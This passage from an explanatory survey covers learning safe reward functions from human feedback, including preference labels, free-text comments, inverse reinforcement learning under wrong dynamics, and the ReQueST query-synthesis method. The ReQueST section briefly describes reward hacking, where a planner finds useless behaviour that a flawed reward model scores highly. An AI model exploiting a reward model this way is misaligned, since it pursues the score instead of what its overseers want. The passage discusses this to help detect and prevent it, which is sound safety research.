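Kazantzidis and colleagues tried to restore the missing information about importance by asking for a reason. In the game where grass is the only danger, the person first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, the program records it as preferred by setting a label m to 1 for the first clip or 0 for the second. If both are safe, the person says which is better, and the program sets m to 0.75 for the first, 0.25 for the second, or 0.5 for a tie. If neither is safe, the program sets m to 0.5 without asking for a preference.

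The effect of these numbers follows from the loss. Its slope with respect to the gap is P − m, so the loss is smallest when P = m, which means that

G₁ − G₂ = ln(m / (1 − m)).

Kazantzidis and colleagues tried weights that included the following.

| Label m | Gap in total reward that minimises the loss |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 1 | no finite value |

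Going from 0.98 to 1 turns a limited preference into an unlimited one. In practice the reward gap stays finite because training stops or because other comparisons limit it. The strength of a safety preference therefore depends partly on details that aren't meant to express anything about safety, such as the learning rate and the length of training.

In plain comparisons, every preference has a label of 1, including a preference for staying on the road. Asking for reasons leaves the safety preferences at 1 and weakens all the others by lowering their label to 0.75.

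A slight improvement and a large one both get a label of 0.75, so the reward model learns differences in performance only roughly. Suppose clip A covers more road than clip B, B covers more than C, and all three are safe. Each comparison has a label of 0.75, which a reward gap of 1.10 fits best. But the gap between A and C must be the sum of the other two, so all three gaps can't be 1.10. If each pair occurs equally often, the best compromise is about 0.76 for each neighbouring pair and 1.51 for A and C.

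Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". Their proof depends on the slope when the model is undecided (P = 0.5), which has size 0.5 for a safety comparison and 0.25 for an ordinary one. At that point, training adjusts the model twice as strongly in response to the safety comparison.

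That is correct at the start of training, but the safety comparison has the larger slope only until P reaches 0.875 for both comparisons. At P = 0.9, the slope has size 0.1 for the safety comparison and 0.15 for the ordinary one, which now pushes its gap back down. The argument also concerns single comparisons. If only one in a hundred involved danger, the other 99 would together push about 50 times as hard at the start, and could outweigh it where the two kinds conflict, for example over speed. Danger was far more common in the experiment, where 325 of the 428 comparisons that at least one of two annotators answered contained an unsafe clip.

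A model can fit every comparison well and still not put safety first when the agent plans. Suppose it has learned a penalty of 5 for touching the grass and a reward of 1.1 for each extra stretch of road. If a plan is long enough to gain five extra stretches by crossing the grass, their total reward of 5.5 exceeds the penalty, so the agent crosses. If safety truly came first, no amount of extra road would outweigh the penalty. The theorem's conclusion is therefore stronger than its proof supports. Raising the safety weight did reduce the time on grass in the racing tests, but that is an experimental result about one game.

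When both clips are unsafe, the label of 0.5 pushes their totals together, even if one car touches the grass for a single step and the other drives on it throughout. If every step on grass gets the same penalty, these two totals can be equal only when that penalty is zero. These comparisons therefore push the penalty down, while comparisons with safe clips push it up.

The annotators also skipped pairs in which one car was returning to the road and the other was leaving it or staying on the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues did not want to reward a car for being on the grass, and thought that calling the clips equal would mislead the model. But the agent then gets no direct evidence that returning is better than staying, and this evidence matters most when every available plan is unsafe.

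Kazantzidis and colleagues' formula for several dangers can make some of these distinctions. It takes the weight from the most serious danger in either clip, so an expert can prefer hitting a pothole to hitting a car. In the version with cars, they kept the default weight at 1 as their reference, because the ordinary preferences now included some warnings, which were answers against cars that were approaching an obstacle. The fixed division between safety reasons and other reasons had classed these warnings as non-safety.

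### Free text

People can say much more in a sentence than a menu allows. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let teachers write whatever they liked. They assumed that the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of known features,

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

where φ lists the features present and w gives the value of each. Their program extracts two things from a remark. The first is its tone ζ, a positive or negative number from an existing sentiment analyser, and the other is a vector f of the features that the remark concerns. It then assumes that

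ζ = f · w + noise

and estimates w by Bayesian linear regression, updating the estimate after each remark.

The vector f depends on the kind of remark. "Good job" refers to everything the learner has just done, "Top left would have been better" refers to the objects in that corner, and "Yellow is bad" refers directly to yellow objects. Suppose the learner has collected one pink square and one blue circle, and the teacher's praise has a tone of +17. Starting from the prior that Sumers and colleagues used, the regression raises the estimated value of both objects from 0 to about 16, because the praise doesn't distinguish between them. A remark about pink squares with the same tone would raise only the estimated value of pink squares.

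To collect natural remarks, Sumers and colleagues put 208 people into pairs to play ten rounds of a game. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes. The teacher, who could see what each shape was worth, then sent messages. Evaluations of what the learner had done appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions of what was valuable in 34%, and instructions about what the learner should have done in 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

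In another experiment, 148 people each taught one of three programs. The basic regression earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds, and a neural network trained on the earlier games earned 35.0%. A second regression also assumed that naming something in a neutral tone is a recommendation, and that whatever the teacher leaves out is probably not worth having. It earned 42.8%, close to the 44.3% earned by human learners, who, unlike the programs, could see their scores.

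These assumptions suit a game about finding valuable objects but seem less suited to warnings. If a teacher says only that the ditch is dangerous, the program also lowers its estimate for every feature the teacher did not mention, including the safe detour. The neural network failed on descriptions with a negative tone, which were rare in its training data, and a warning such as "Ditches are bad" has that tone.

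Tone is also a poor measure of importance. If a calm engineer and an excited passenger described the same hazard, the regression would infer a larger penalty from the passenger's comment.

### Language models as interpreters

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) replaced the sentiment analyser with a large language model. The language model receives the comment, the agent's trajectory and a list of landmarks with their positions, and returns particular states, each labelled 1 or 0. These labelled states are then used to train the reward model. For example, "Go above the clock" becomes a label of 1 for the square above the clock, even if the agent has never been there.

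In one experiment, 26 people tried to guide an agent along a hidden path in a small grid. Without instructions, people wrote comments such as "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which were useless because the agent could see neither the path nor the star. When people were given a short list of instructions, a single comment reduced the agent's error by 42%, more than a true reward for every visited state did. After four such comments, the agent followed the path perfectly in 25.5% of trials, about the same as with the true rewards (25.0%). Comparisons and uninstructed comments never produced a perfect path.

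The early advantage over true rewards matters for unsafe states because a person can mention a ditch before the agent gets near it. But the grid contained no dangers, and a step into a ditch would have been labeled 0, the same as a harmless step off the path. Even with instructions, only 70.6% of the labels were correct, though newer language models reduced the agent's error by a further 23% to 30%.

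In the experiment, the method also easily beat a sentiment baseline. That baseline spread one tone score evenly over the whole trajectory, so it left out the part of Sumers and colleagues' method that works out which features a comment concerns. The result shows that locating a comment in the trajectory is valuable, but it does not show that a language model does this better than their full regression.

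Other researchers have language models write the reward function as code from a description of the goal. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues object that people often find it easier to criticise an outcome than to state precisely what they want. If nobody foresaw a hazard, criticising the outcome may be the only option.

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, took a middle course between comparisons and free text. The person watches one robot trajectory and says how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". Before it meets any user, the system learns from pairs of trajectories A and B, each with a phrase describing how B differs from A. Neural networks turn the trajectories into vectors φ_A and φ_B and the phrase into a vector ψ, and training minimises

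−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)))).

This is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, but here it connects words to differences instead of preferences. "Move faster" is the right phrase whenever B is faster, even if nobody wants speed. The system can then use each user's remarks to learn what that user prefers. In tests with people, subjective ratings were 23.9% higher on average than with ordinary comparisons, and the method was 11.3% more time-efficient. Such a phrase gives a direction but no stopping point, so an expert who asks for more distance from the stove has not said how much is safe.

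### Who supplies the features?

All of these systems need someone to connect words to what they refer to before the expert comments. Sumers and colleagues wrote lists of synonyms by hand, so that "magenta" and "violet" would both count as pink. Their neural network didn't need the lists, but it still produced values for a fixed set of nine features. Hirota and colleagues supplied the connection through a collection of described pairs. If the robot comes equally close to broken glass in both members of every pair, the system has no examples from which to learn what a remark about glass refers to.

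A language model can interpret the term "broken glass", but the designers still have to write a prompt for each environment, and the glass has to appear in the states or in the list of landmarks. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues reduced this work by using an object detector to find and name landmarks. In their robot-arm experiment, a comment might specify where the arm should be but not how fast its joints should move, so the program filled in the missing values at random from previously observed states. The training data therefore included particular speeds that the expert had not specified.

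The problem is most serious for unknown dangers. One of the main reasons to allow free text is that an expert can easily mention a hazard the designers overlooked. But if the agent's description of the world leaves out that hazard, the program will either ignore the comment or apply it to something else.

### A low reward or a separate limit?

A penalty lets the planner accept more danger in exchange for more progress. With a separate constraint, the planner picks the best plan among those whose estimated chance of danger is below some limit.

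A penalty for slipping and a limit on the chance of slipping can lead to the same behaviour in one situation and different behaviour in the next. Suppose that in the robot's building a slip into the ditch subtracts 300 and changes nothing else. The corridor is worth 3 more than the detour, so the robot takes it whenever the chance of slipping is below 3/300, or 1%. If somebody in a hurry makes each step subtract 2 instead of 1, the corridor is worth 6 more and the robot accepts a chance of up to 2%, although nobody has said that the ditch is less dangerous. With a 1% limit, the robot would still accept a chance of only up to 1%.

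A designer must choose the 1% limit, just as they had to choose −10. The estimate of danger still comes from feedback and may be wrong. If every plan exceeds the limit, the agent needs another rule.

Comparisons alone cannot establish a limit, because they do not show whether either clip is acceptable. Labels can establish one, as can the yes-or-no questions about safety that Kazantzidis and colleagues asked. However, their formula assigns 0.5 both to two unsafe clips and to two equally good safe clips, so it loses part of the answer. A separate classifier trained on the same answers would distinguish these cases without more queries.

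Rahtz and colleagues wrote that a learned constraint would make "an invaluable comparison" with their method, but they did not test one. They pointed out that nobody could evaluate such an agent safely without a simulator. A learned simulator could at least provide a first check. On balance, a limit seems better for dangers that the expert would not accept for any amount of progress, and a low reward seems better for dangers they would accept for enough progress, such as a wheel on the grass. When no safe plan exists, the agent would still need to know which of two unsafe plans is worse, so the expert would have to answer the comparisons that the racing annotators skipped.

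## Can the expert's reward be recovered when the dynamics are unknown?

Experts also show what they want by what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from this behaviour. It needs an assumption about what the expert expected each action to do, and a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward wrong even if the expert acts perfectly.

In the robot's building, reaching the goal adds 10 and each step subtracts 1. Suppose that anyone who uses the corridor slips into the ditch with probability 0.2, that a fall costs D and ends the episode, and that both steps have to be paid for either way. The corridor is then worth

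0.8 · 10 − 2 − 0.2D = 6 − 0.2D

and the detour is worth 5. An expert who takes the detour therefore has a D above 5. It could be 6 or 6 million, so this isn't much to learn, but it is correct.

Now suppose the learner knows the 10 and the 1 but not the chance of slipping. If it assumes that nobody ever slips, it values the corridor at 8 and can explain the detour only by adding a penalty of more than 3 for using the corridor. It learns nothing about the ditch, because D never enters the total. If it assumes a slip chance of 0.5, it values the corridor at 3 − 0.5D and can infer from the detour only that D is above −4. It then can't rule out that the expert likes falling in, because missing the goal half the time is reason enough to avoid the corridor.

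For any assumed slip chance p above zero, the detour implies that D > 3/p − 10.

| Assumed slip chance | What the detour implies |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | D > 290 |
| 0.1 | D > 20 |
| 0.2 (true) | D > 5 |
| 0.3 | D > 0 |
| 0.5 | D > −4 |

Somebody then builds a fence that makes falling impossible. The expert switches to the corridor, and so does a robot that assumed a slip chance of 0.2 or 0.5, provided it knows what the fence does. The robot that assumed no slipping keeps taking the detour, because it put its penalty on the corridor and the fence doesn't remove that penalty. Its reward function is still wrong even though the dynamics it assumed are now correct. If somebody moved the ditch next to the detour instead, this robot would walk beside the ditch, and its reward function would not penalize falling in.

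A low fence that only halves the slip chance is a harder test. The corridor is then worth 7 − 0.1D, so entering it is right only if D is below 20. The robot that assumed a slip chance of 0.5 might have settled on D = 0, in which case it would enter even if the expert's D is 100. The robot that knew the true slip chance has learned only that D is above 5, so it may choose wrongly too.

### Estimating the dynamics and the reward together

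An obvious remedy is to estimate p and D together. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a similar tradition in econometrics, in which economists try to recover people's rewards, discount rate and beliefs about the dynamics from their choices.

The expert's own demonstrations are a poor source for this in the ditch example. An expert who always takes the detour never enters the corridor, so the learner has no slips to count. Every pair of values with D > 3/p − 10 fits the behaviour equally well, so the learner can't tell whether falling into the ditch is rare and disastrous or frequent and minor. It needs recordings of someone else in the corridor, or some other knowledge of how slippery the corridor is. This is one reason to collect recordings for the dynamics separately, as Rahtz and colleagues did.

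### What behaviour leaves open when the dynamics are known

Knowing the dynamics doesn't remove all the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much remains under the usual assumptions about how experts choose. One such assumption is that the expert is optimal. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, is that the expert usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones:

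P(a in state s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. A larger β means the expert makes fewer mistakes. A third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the expert also values randomness in their own behaviour.

The expert's mistakes are informative, just as inconsistent choices are in comparisons. If β is 1 and the expert takes the detour nine times out of ten, the detour must again be worth about 2.2 more than the corridor. With the true slip chance of 0.2, this gives a D of about 16. The same behaviour gives about 42 if the learner assumes a slip chance of 0.1, and about 0.4 if it assumes 0.5. The learner gets an estimate of D instead of a bound, but the estimate still depends on the dynamics it assumes.

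This calculation took the values of the goal and the steps as known. When the whole reward function is unknown, two kinds of change to it leave the expert's behaviour untouched. The older one is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and define

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping adds Φ to the reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, with the discount taken into account. The intermediate terms cancel along a trajectory, so the return changes only by −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Potential shaping therefore never changes which policy is better, whatever the dynamics.

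The other change is redistribution over next states. Two reward functions differ in this way if, for every state and action, they have the same average reward over the possible next states:

E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)], with s′ drawn from τ(s, a).

In the corridor, adding 100 to the penalty for falling and 25 to the reward for getting across gives an average change of −0.2 · 100 + 0.8 · 25 = 0, so the expert would behave exactly as before. Rewards for transitions that never happen can change by any amount without affecting the expert's behavior.

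Skalse and Abate prove that the policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy expert determines the reward function only up to potential shaping and redistribution. They also prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically in an environment exactly when they differ only by these two changes and multiplication by a positive constant. Either expert's policy is therefore enough to recover the full ranking of policies in that environment. An optimal expert's policy reveals less, because it doesn't show which mistakes would be worse. The learner can't be sure of an optimal expert's full ranking unless the environment has only one state and two actions.

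This is encouraging if the robot stays where the expert was. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of the method. It inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Roads suit the method well because the result of each turn is predictable.

It is less encouraging for dangers outside the expert's experience. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to continuous states and actions, and count any change to rewards in situations the expert never reaches as undetectable. Behaviour may not determine the reward even in states the expert often visits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition on the dynamics under which behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant.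 The condition fails, for example, when part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does. An expert who hates working in thunderstorms but can't affect the weather may behave just like one who enjoys them.

### Why new dynamics expose the difference

Redistribution is harmless only while the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the reward function subtracts an extra 100 for falling and adds 25 for crossing. Once the high fence is built, every attempt succeeds, so the corridor is worth 33 instead of 8. With the opposite signs, it would be worth −17 and the robot would take the detour. Both reward functions match everything the expert did before the fence was built.

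The transfer theorem of Skalse and Abate generalizes this. Suppose redistributing reward under the dynamics τ₁ doesn't change the data, which is true for all three models of the expert. Then for any τ₂ that differs from τ₁, even in a single state, two reward functions can fit the same data but have different optimal policies under τ₂.

They also prove a quantitative version. To compare two reward functions, they remove the effects of shaping and redistribution, rescale both functions to length 1, and take half the remaining distance. This gives a distance of 0 when the functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. However close τ₁ and τ₂ are, and whatever the expert does under τ₁, the reward functions that fit the expert's behavior are spread over a distance of 1 under τ₂, the largest possible.

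Their example is a grid where the floor is slippery during the demonstrations. An agent that tries to move right lands to the right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives +1 for landing in any of the three squares on the right and −1 for any of the three on the left. A second gives −1 for the square directly to the right and +2 for each of the two diagonal ones, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average +1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for going up or down. Once the floor is dry, moves no longer end on the diagonals, so the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

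A change in the discount rate can do similar damage, because potential shaping cancels only if the learner and the expert discount equally. Suppose the expert discounts each step by 0.99. Adding 990 for entering a certain room and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it on the next step cancel out for this expert, since 0.99 · 1,000 = 990. But a learner that discounts by 0.95 discounts the exit penalty to 950 and gains 40 from every visit. Skalse and Abate prove that transfer to a different discount rate can fail as badly as transfer to different dynamics, unless the agent's actions have no effect in any state.

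### When the learner assumes the wrong dynamics

In the transfer theorem, the learner interprets the expert correctly and then moves to a new place. The robot that assumed no slipping made its error while interpreting the expert, a case Skalse and Abate also cover. If the expert's policy is based on τ₂ and the learner assumes any different τ₁, the learner is not guaranteed to find a reward function with the right optimal policies under τ₁, τ₂ or any other dynamics. It is also not guaranteed to get within any distance below 0.5 of the true reward function.

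The 0.5 comes from the transfer theorem. If two reward functions at distance 1 lead to the same behaviour, the learner must give the same answer for both, and that answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. So the theorem doesn't show that a small error in the dynamics always leads to a large error in the reward, and in the corridor the resulting error is small. If the learner is given the form of the reward, "10 for the goal, −1 per step, −D for a fall", and uses a slip chance of 0.21 instead of 0.2, its lower bound on D is 4.3 instead of 5. The theorem gives such a large error because it allows every transition to have an unrelated reward. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward function is probably simple or sparse, and the learner looks for one of that kind, a guarantee only has to hold within that smaller class. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021),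 in which a wrong model of the expert led to large errors in the reward but a better model reduced them.

If the learner is wrong only about β, it still recovers the expert's ranking of policies, because a wrong β just multiplies the reward function by a constant. Misjudging how careful the expert is therefore seems much less serious than misjudging the floor.

The learner can't detect wrong dynamics by checking how well a reward function fits the expert's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, under the maximum-entropy model, any policy that gives every action a positive probability has a reward function that explains it. The learner can adopt a convention that picks one of the many reward functions that fit, but if its model of the expert is wrong, that one need not be the expert's. A learner with the wrong dynamics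 for the corridor can therefore reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly and still report the wrong reward function.

One response is to design algorithms meant to tolerate wrong dynamics. Viano and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the learner has the wrong dynamics and proposed one such algorithm. Skalse and Abate cite it as an example of the kind of method the field needs. Such a method may limit the damage, but it cannot recover information about the reward that the expert's behaviour in a single environment doesn't reveal.

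### Watching the expert in several environments

More environments can help a great deal. Low fences of different heights would let the learner watch the expert at several chances of slipping. If the expert takes the detour when the chance is 3% and the corridor when it is 2%, D must be between 90 and 140.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied rewards attached to states and let the experimenter choose any dynamics. Some ambiguity remains after every experiment, because adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number never changes the optimal behaviour, and an expert who is indifferent to everything might do anything. Amin and Singh treat the constant and the scale as a matter of units and show that experiments can remove the rest of the ambiguity.

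Their procedure first has the expert choose between staying in one state and moving to another. A single experiment can offer this choice for many pairs of states at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the expert chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting α until the expert is indifferent shows where the state lies between the two extremes. With 1,000 states, about 30 experiments are enough to place every state to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

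But whoever sets α must already control the dynamics, and the expert must know α. In the real world, a gamble that risks the worst state would also sometimes end there. The procedure shows that behaviour can contain enough information to recover the reward, but an agent that doesn't know its dynamics could not carry it out.

Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. Suppose the expert always walks to square x and passes through y on the way. The expert may value only x, or may also value y a little. The experimenter can find out which by blocking some of the paths, and can compare the two values by making x much further away than y. In a simulated 10 × 10 maze, where the most valuable square was worth 10, the best method that used a single maze still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

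Later work needs far fewer environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and colleagues (2021) and others with showing that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and the action, so that redistribution over next states is no longer possible. A false reward function can then survive both environments only if it differs from the true one by potential shaping in each, which requires potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ with

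γE₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γE₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s)

for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ are averages under the two sets of dynamics. If only constant potentials satisfy this, the reward is known up to a constant.

This doesn't contradict the transfer theorem, which concerns a single environment and lets the reward depend on the next state. But the restriction rules out a penalty for stepping into the corridor, because the average penalty is 0.2D before the low fence and 0.1D after it, so it isn't a fixed function of the state and the action. The designers would have to penalize a step that the robot takes inside the ditch, so that the same number applies everywhere.

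Villin and colleagues ask which environments the expert should demonstrate in when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their learner first tries each available environment in turn, then picks the one where a demonstration should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. Their bound on the loss in a new environment is the sum of a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations and a term that stays fixed. The fixed term measures how much the new environment depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments could reveal. For example, if nobody can slip in any of the training buildings, no number of demonstrations there will determine D.

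They tested this with 100 demonstrations in random environments with 20 states, and then measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics.

| Method | Loss × 100, evenly varied training set | Loss × 100, unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most informative environment from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Taking each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learning a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
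| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Learning a reward in a single environment did worse than copying the expert. The learned reward transferred better than copied behaviour only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments.

In a maze task with 100 layouts, a learner that actively chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The active learner often picked unsolvable mazes. When every goal is out of reach and the rest of the maze is open, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. The experts followed the assumed model exactly, and the learner knew the dynamics of every maze, so the results address the ambiguity of the reward but not the problem of unknown dynamics.

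### When the expert is wrong about the dynamics

So far the expert has known how slippery the corridor is, but real experts act on what they believe. Suppose the true slip chance is 0.2, but the expert believes it is 0.5 and doesn't mind the ditch, so D = 0. The expert thinks the corridor is worth 3 and therefore takes the detour. A learner that knows the true slip chance concludes that D is above 5 and becomes too cautious.

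The opposite error is more dangerous. If an expert whose D is 1,000 takes the corridor because they haven't noticed that the floor is wet, the learner concludes that D is below 5. It may then accept a serious risk of falling to save a few steps.

The theorem on wrong dynamics covers both cases, because τ₂ only has to be the dynamics the expert had in mind. A learner that knows the true dynamics can still misinterpret an expert who believed in different ones. It needs to know what the expert believed about the dynamics to interpret their behaviour, and it needs the true dynamics to plan its own actions.

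One way to learn what the expert believes is to watch them act where their reward is already known. In a game that subtracts D points for a fall, with the other values unchanged, a player takes the detour only if they believe the chance of slipping is above 3/(10 + D). This threshold is 10% with a penalty of 20 points and 20% with a penalty of 5. Varying the penalty reveals the belief, as long as the player cares about the points and brings the same beliefs to the real corridor. It may be simpler to ask the expert how often they think people slip, or to show them recordings of the corridor before they give any demonstrations.

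### When the expert isn't rational

People's decisions depend on more than their beliefs. Skalse and Abate note that people discount the future differently from how the standard models assume and are often sensitive to risk. An expert might avoid the corridor only because they dislike risk. It would be convenient to learn both how the expert decides and what they want from the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved several impossibility results for this approach. As Skalse and Abate summarise them, a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation can always find degenerate solutions. Such solutions can arise in the detour example, where the expert may hate the ditch and choose well, love the ditch and always choose badly, or want nothing and take the detour out of habit. All three explanations predict the same steps, so more recordings of the same kind will not distinguish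 them.

But the learner doesn't have to rely on behaviour alone. If the expert also says that falling in would be terrible, and the learner assumes that people generally mean what they say, the second and third explanations become implausible. This is still an assumption about the expert, but it is weaker than a complete theory of how they decide. Another option is to learn the expert's biases first and then the reward, though Shah and colleagues (2019) found significant practical difficulties with this approach.

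The learner can also be wrong about which options the expert had. Suppose the corridor was locked during the demonstration. The expert took the detour because there was no other way, but a learner that assumes the corridor was open will infer that D is above 5. Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied such errors and showed that they can be catastrophic. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the expert chooses between two clips that the system picked.

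### Which feedback depends on the dynamics?

The same distinction applies to every form of feedback. The learner can interpret some feedback just from what the expert was looking at, but for the rest it also needs the expert's prediction of what would happen next.

| Feedback | What the expert has to judge |
|---|---|
| Label on a visible state or transition | What is shown |
| Comparison of two complete trajectories | Everything shown in both |
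| Comparison of clips that stop early | What is shown, and often what would follow |
| Curve showing progress towards a goal | How much remains to be done from each moment |
| Advice on an action, or a veto | Everything the action might lead to |
| Demonstration | The same, for every alternative the expert considered |

Advice such as "don't take the corridor" is a judgement about Q*, which combines the reward with the dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that wrong dynamics are a problem for anything computed from Q*, so the problem remains even if an expert recommends the best action at every step. When Saunders and colleagues' overseers blocked an action, their judgement also depended on the dynamics, because they had to predict the catastrophe the action would cause.

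If the expert instead labels the robot's fall into the ditch itself, the label is "unsafe" whether the fall happens once in five attempts or once in a million. The fall and the successful crossing get separate labels, so redistribution can be detected from the data, and the transfer theorem doesn't apply.

Comparisons of complete trajectories can do nearly as well. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions that give the same preferences between trajectories from the same starting state, including gambles between them, differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale. Neither changes which policy is best, whatever the dynamics, as long as the discount rate stays the same. But the comparisons must include trajectories that the current dynamics rarely or never produce, such as falls over a fence that has always held.

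Even a label is independent of the dynamics only if the expert judges what the picture shows rather than what might happen next. An expert who labels the dry floor beside a ditch unsafe is predicting that the robot will slip into the ditch, and the robot will keep avoiding that floor even after someone builds a fence along the edge.

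## How can an agent learn about unsafe states without entering them?

An expert can label a simulated picture of a fall just as they can label one from a camera. If a simulator can produce a convincing fall into a ditch, the robot can therefore learn, without falling in, that the expert considers this unsafe. ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which Reddy and colleagues released in December 2019, uses this idea.

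### From recordings to a working agent

The method has six steps.

1. The designers collect recordings of behaviour in the real environment. These contain states and actions but no rewards.
2. They train a trajectory model on the recordings. It has two parts, a model of where episodes start and a model of the dynamics, and together these make up the learned simulator.
3. A program uses the simulator to synthesise imagined trajectories that should be informative.
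4. The expert labels every transition in them as good, unsafe or neutral.
5. The program trains several neural networks (an ensemble) to predict these labels, then goes back to step 3 and uses the improved reward model to find new questions.
6. Once the expert is satisfied with the reward model, the designers deploy the planner, which carries out the start of its best plan and then plans again.

In the racing game, a state is a picture, and predicting every pixel of the next one would be difficult, so the program first compresses each picture into a short list of numbers. The dynamics model, a network with a memory of earlier frames, then predicts the next list, and a decoder turns that list back into a picture that a person could judge.

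Only the recordings and the final deployment involve the real environment, so the agent can drive off the road many times in between without damaging anything.

Leike and Reddy leave it to the expert to decide when the reward model is good enough. The expert can't tell this by inspecting the networks, but some of the questions show clips of the behaviour to which the current reward model assigns the highest reward, which is roughly what the planner would do next. If these clips look right to the expert for several rounds in a row, the agent may be ready, at least for the starting states that the simulator produces.

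### Choosing the questions

If the simulator just produced random trajectories, the expert would spend most of their time labelling uneventful ones. ReQueST instead searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the expert's answer should be, p(τ) is the probability that the trajectory model gives to τ, and λ sets how much realism counts. Leaving aside how likely the actions are,

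log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + log p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) + log p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) + …

so a trajectory loses points for an unlikely starting state and for every unlikely step. The search uses gradients. The program starts with some trajectory, calculates how small changes to it would affect the total, and changes it in the direction that helps most.

Ideally J would be the value of information, meaning how much the answer would improve the agent's later behaviour. To compute that exactly, the program would have to retrain the networks and replan for every possible answer to every possible question. With three labels, even a 10-step trajectory has 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, possible sets of answers. Reddy and colleagues instead use four simpler scores, each of which produces its own kind of question. They describe the four kinds for the racing game on their project page.

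| What J favours | Error that the question can expose | Example from the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the networks | A case that the labels so far do not settle | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the model considers good | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | Safe behaviour that the model considers dangerous | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
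| Novelty | A danger that all the networks miss | The car stays still |

Disagreement measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how uncertain each prediction is. If all the networks give a step a 50% chance of being good and a 50% chance of being unsafe, the step scores low. The picture may be ambiguous, and another label might not help much. If two networks predict with certainty that the step is good and two predict with certainty that it is unsafe, the step scores high, and a single label will prove at least two of them wrong.

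The high-reward questions are meant to expose reward hacking before it can happen. A planner searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so if the reward model wrongly assigns a high reward to some useless behaviour, the planner will tend to find it. ReQueST first runs much the same search in the simulator and shows the result to the expert.

Low-reward questions can expose false alarms, which high-reward questions miss. If the model wrongly treats a safe shortcut as dangerous, the planner and a search for high reward both avoid it. A search for low reward can find the shortcut because it looks for whatever the model scores lowest. Low-reward questions also produce examples of real danger, which are rare in ordinary recordings.

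If every network confidently predicts a neutral reward for the ditch, none of the searches for disagreement, high reward or low reward will target it. Novelty questions instead show the expert trajectories unlike those already labelled, whatever reward the networks predict. They are the main protection against a danger that the reward model does not predict at all.

### How realistic should a question be?

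A large λ keeps the program to trajectories that are likely under the simulator, but with a small λ it will query the expert about almost any trajectory that scores well on J.

Suppose the program is comparing two questions about the ditch. In one, the robot slips into the ditch from the corridor, which has a probability of 0.2 in the simulator, and J is 0.5. In the other, the robot passes straight through a wall into the ditch. This has a probability of one in a million, and J is 0.6 because the expert has never labelled anything like it. The two totals are

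0.5 + λ ln 0.2 = 0.5 − 1.6λ

0.6 + λ ln 0.000001 = 0.6 − 13.8λ

so the program asks about the wall if λ is below about 0.008, and about the slip otherwise.

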